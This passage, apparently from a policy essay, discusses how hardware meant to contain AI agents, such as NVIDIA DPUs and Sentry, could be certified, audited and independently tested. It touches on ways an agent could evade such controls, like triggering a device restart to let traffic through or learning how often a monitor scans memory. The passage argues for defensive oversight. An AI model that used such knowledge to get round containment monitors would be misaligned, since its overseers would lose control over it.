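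Functional safety offers a useful way to quantify failure. For equipment that operates continuously, SIL 3, the second-strictest of the standard's four levels, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. A company running 1,000 DPUs all year accumulates 8.76 million hours, so it could expect less than one dangerous failure a year across all of them. A DPU letting traffic through while restarting would count as a dangerous failure. The calculation works for worn-out parts and power cuts, but not for an agent that learns how to trigger a restart, because it can cause the failure at any time.

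NVIDIA's licenses show how far these products are from that standard. Under the general license, customers acknowledge that NVIDIA has not tested or certified the software for critical applications. The DOCA license prohibits uses in which a failure could cause injury, death or catastrophic damage, and caps NVIDIA's total liability at $10. Software companies commonly use such terms, and a large customer can negotiate better ones. Still, anyone buying a monitor to restrain a dangerous AI system should ask which terms cover it.

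Common Criteria looks like the best starting point for a new certificate, because it lets a group of governments or buyers write requirements for a whole type of product. They could write a set for devices that contain AI agents, specifying an attacker who controls the server and requiring results from the shared benchmark. Certified TPMs have leaked their keys, so the certificate should list the attacks the laboratory tried. Evaluations can take many months, and the vendor may change the product in that time, so routine updates would need a faster check.

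### Audits due from December 2026

Six companies, including NVIDIA, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. They committed to internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have the board committee meet by then.

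These audits could cover enforcement hardware, but only indirectly. The controls must keep models from getting into technical systems in unexpected ways, which is what Sentry is for. If a signatory relied on Sentry to contain its models, an auditor assessing whether the controls work would have good reason to test it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* explains that the commitments concern companies that train and deploy advanced models. They therefore don't seem to require NVIDIA to submit the security products it sells to others for auditing.

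An auditor could also do very little. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no detailed technical standards for what auditors must test, carries no penalties and isn't legally binding. An auditor could confirm in an afternoon that a company has installed Sentry, but would need months to find out whether it works. The board committees are supposed to meet one month after the deadline for hiring the auditor, so the first reports will probably contain more description of the controls than test results.

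A federal task force could still recommend that auditors test any hardware on which a company's safety case depends. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days of October 4, or by about February 1, 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires large developers of frontier AI to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. This duty also falls on the developer, not on the maker of its security hardware. But a developer that cites a DPU in its safety plan might have to show the auditor evidence that it works, and could then demand test results from NVIDIA. Developers with a legal deadline may have more success getting those results than academics have had.

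### How much to publish

Vendors have a legitimate reason to keep some findings secret. A published attack helps criminals until customers install the fix, and AI models can now turn a vague description into a working attack much faster than most people could. Test results can also help an AI agent evade monitoring, for example by revealing how often a monitor scans memory.

Most of the information buyers need, such as the 99th percentile of containment latency, the share of missed violations and the test conditions, is much less dangerous to publish because it doesn't include a way to escape containment. Testers could publish this information immediately and give the details of any flaw to the vendor, then release those details once the flaw is fixed or the deadline passes. They could also publish a hash of the full report on the first day, so that nobody could later soften the report without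 detection.

Keeping the whole design secret is harder to defend. A well-funded attacker can buy the product and take it apart, while the license may hold back honest researchers. Secrecy also defeats the purpose of hardware that rival governments would both have to trust. Baker and colleagues suggest that NIST could run a contest to attack proposed verification methods. NIST did something similar when it replaced the DES cipher. It published 15 candidate designs and let experts around the world, including rival designers, attack them before it chose a winner in 2000. Such a contest would suit an open device like a network tap better than a commercial product whose maker wants to protect its code.

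### Who pays the testers

In most certification schemes, the vendor chooses a laboratory from an approved list and pays it. A laboratory with a reputation for strictness could therefore lose customers. Government accreditation helps, because a laboratory that passes bad products can lose its license to test.

AI evaluation has a similar problem. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that METR, a respected nonprofit evaluator, receives computing credits from the companies whose models it tests, and that organizations without such relationships often can't get full access. The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Hatheway proposes independent institutes funded by governments and philanthropists. These institutes would be freer to publish unfavorable results, but without a legal right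 of access they would still depend on vendors for anything they couldn't buy.

Vendors could fund the testing without choosing who does it. If 30 vendors each contributed $100,000 a year, a benchmark organization would have $3 million, enough for several source reviews and many tests of purchased systems at the rough prices above. The organization would assign laboratories at random and publish every result, including results for vendors that withdrew partway through. Public money could pay for testing products whose makers refused to join, and for testing physical attacks that matter to governments but that few commercial customers would pay to have tested.

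Testers' right to publish probably matters more than who funds them. Google has a commercial interest in Intel's chips but still published a flaw that allowed a complete takeover. A laboratory with no financial ties to NVIDIA would be little use to the public if it needed NVIDIA's permission to publish its results.
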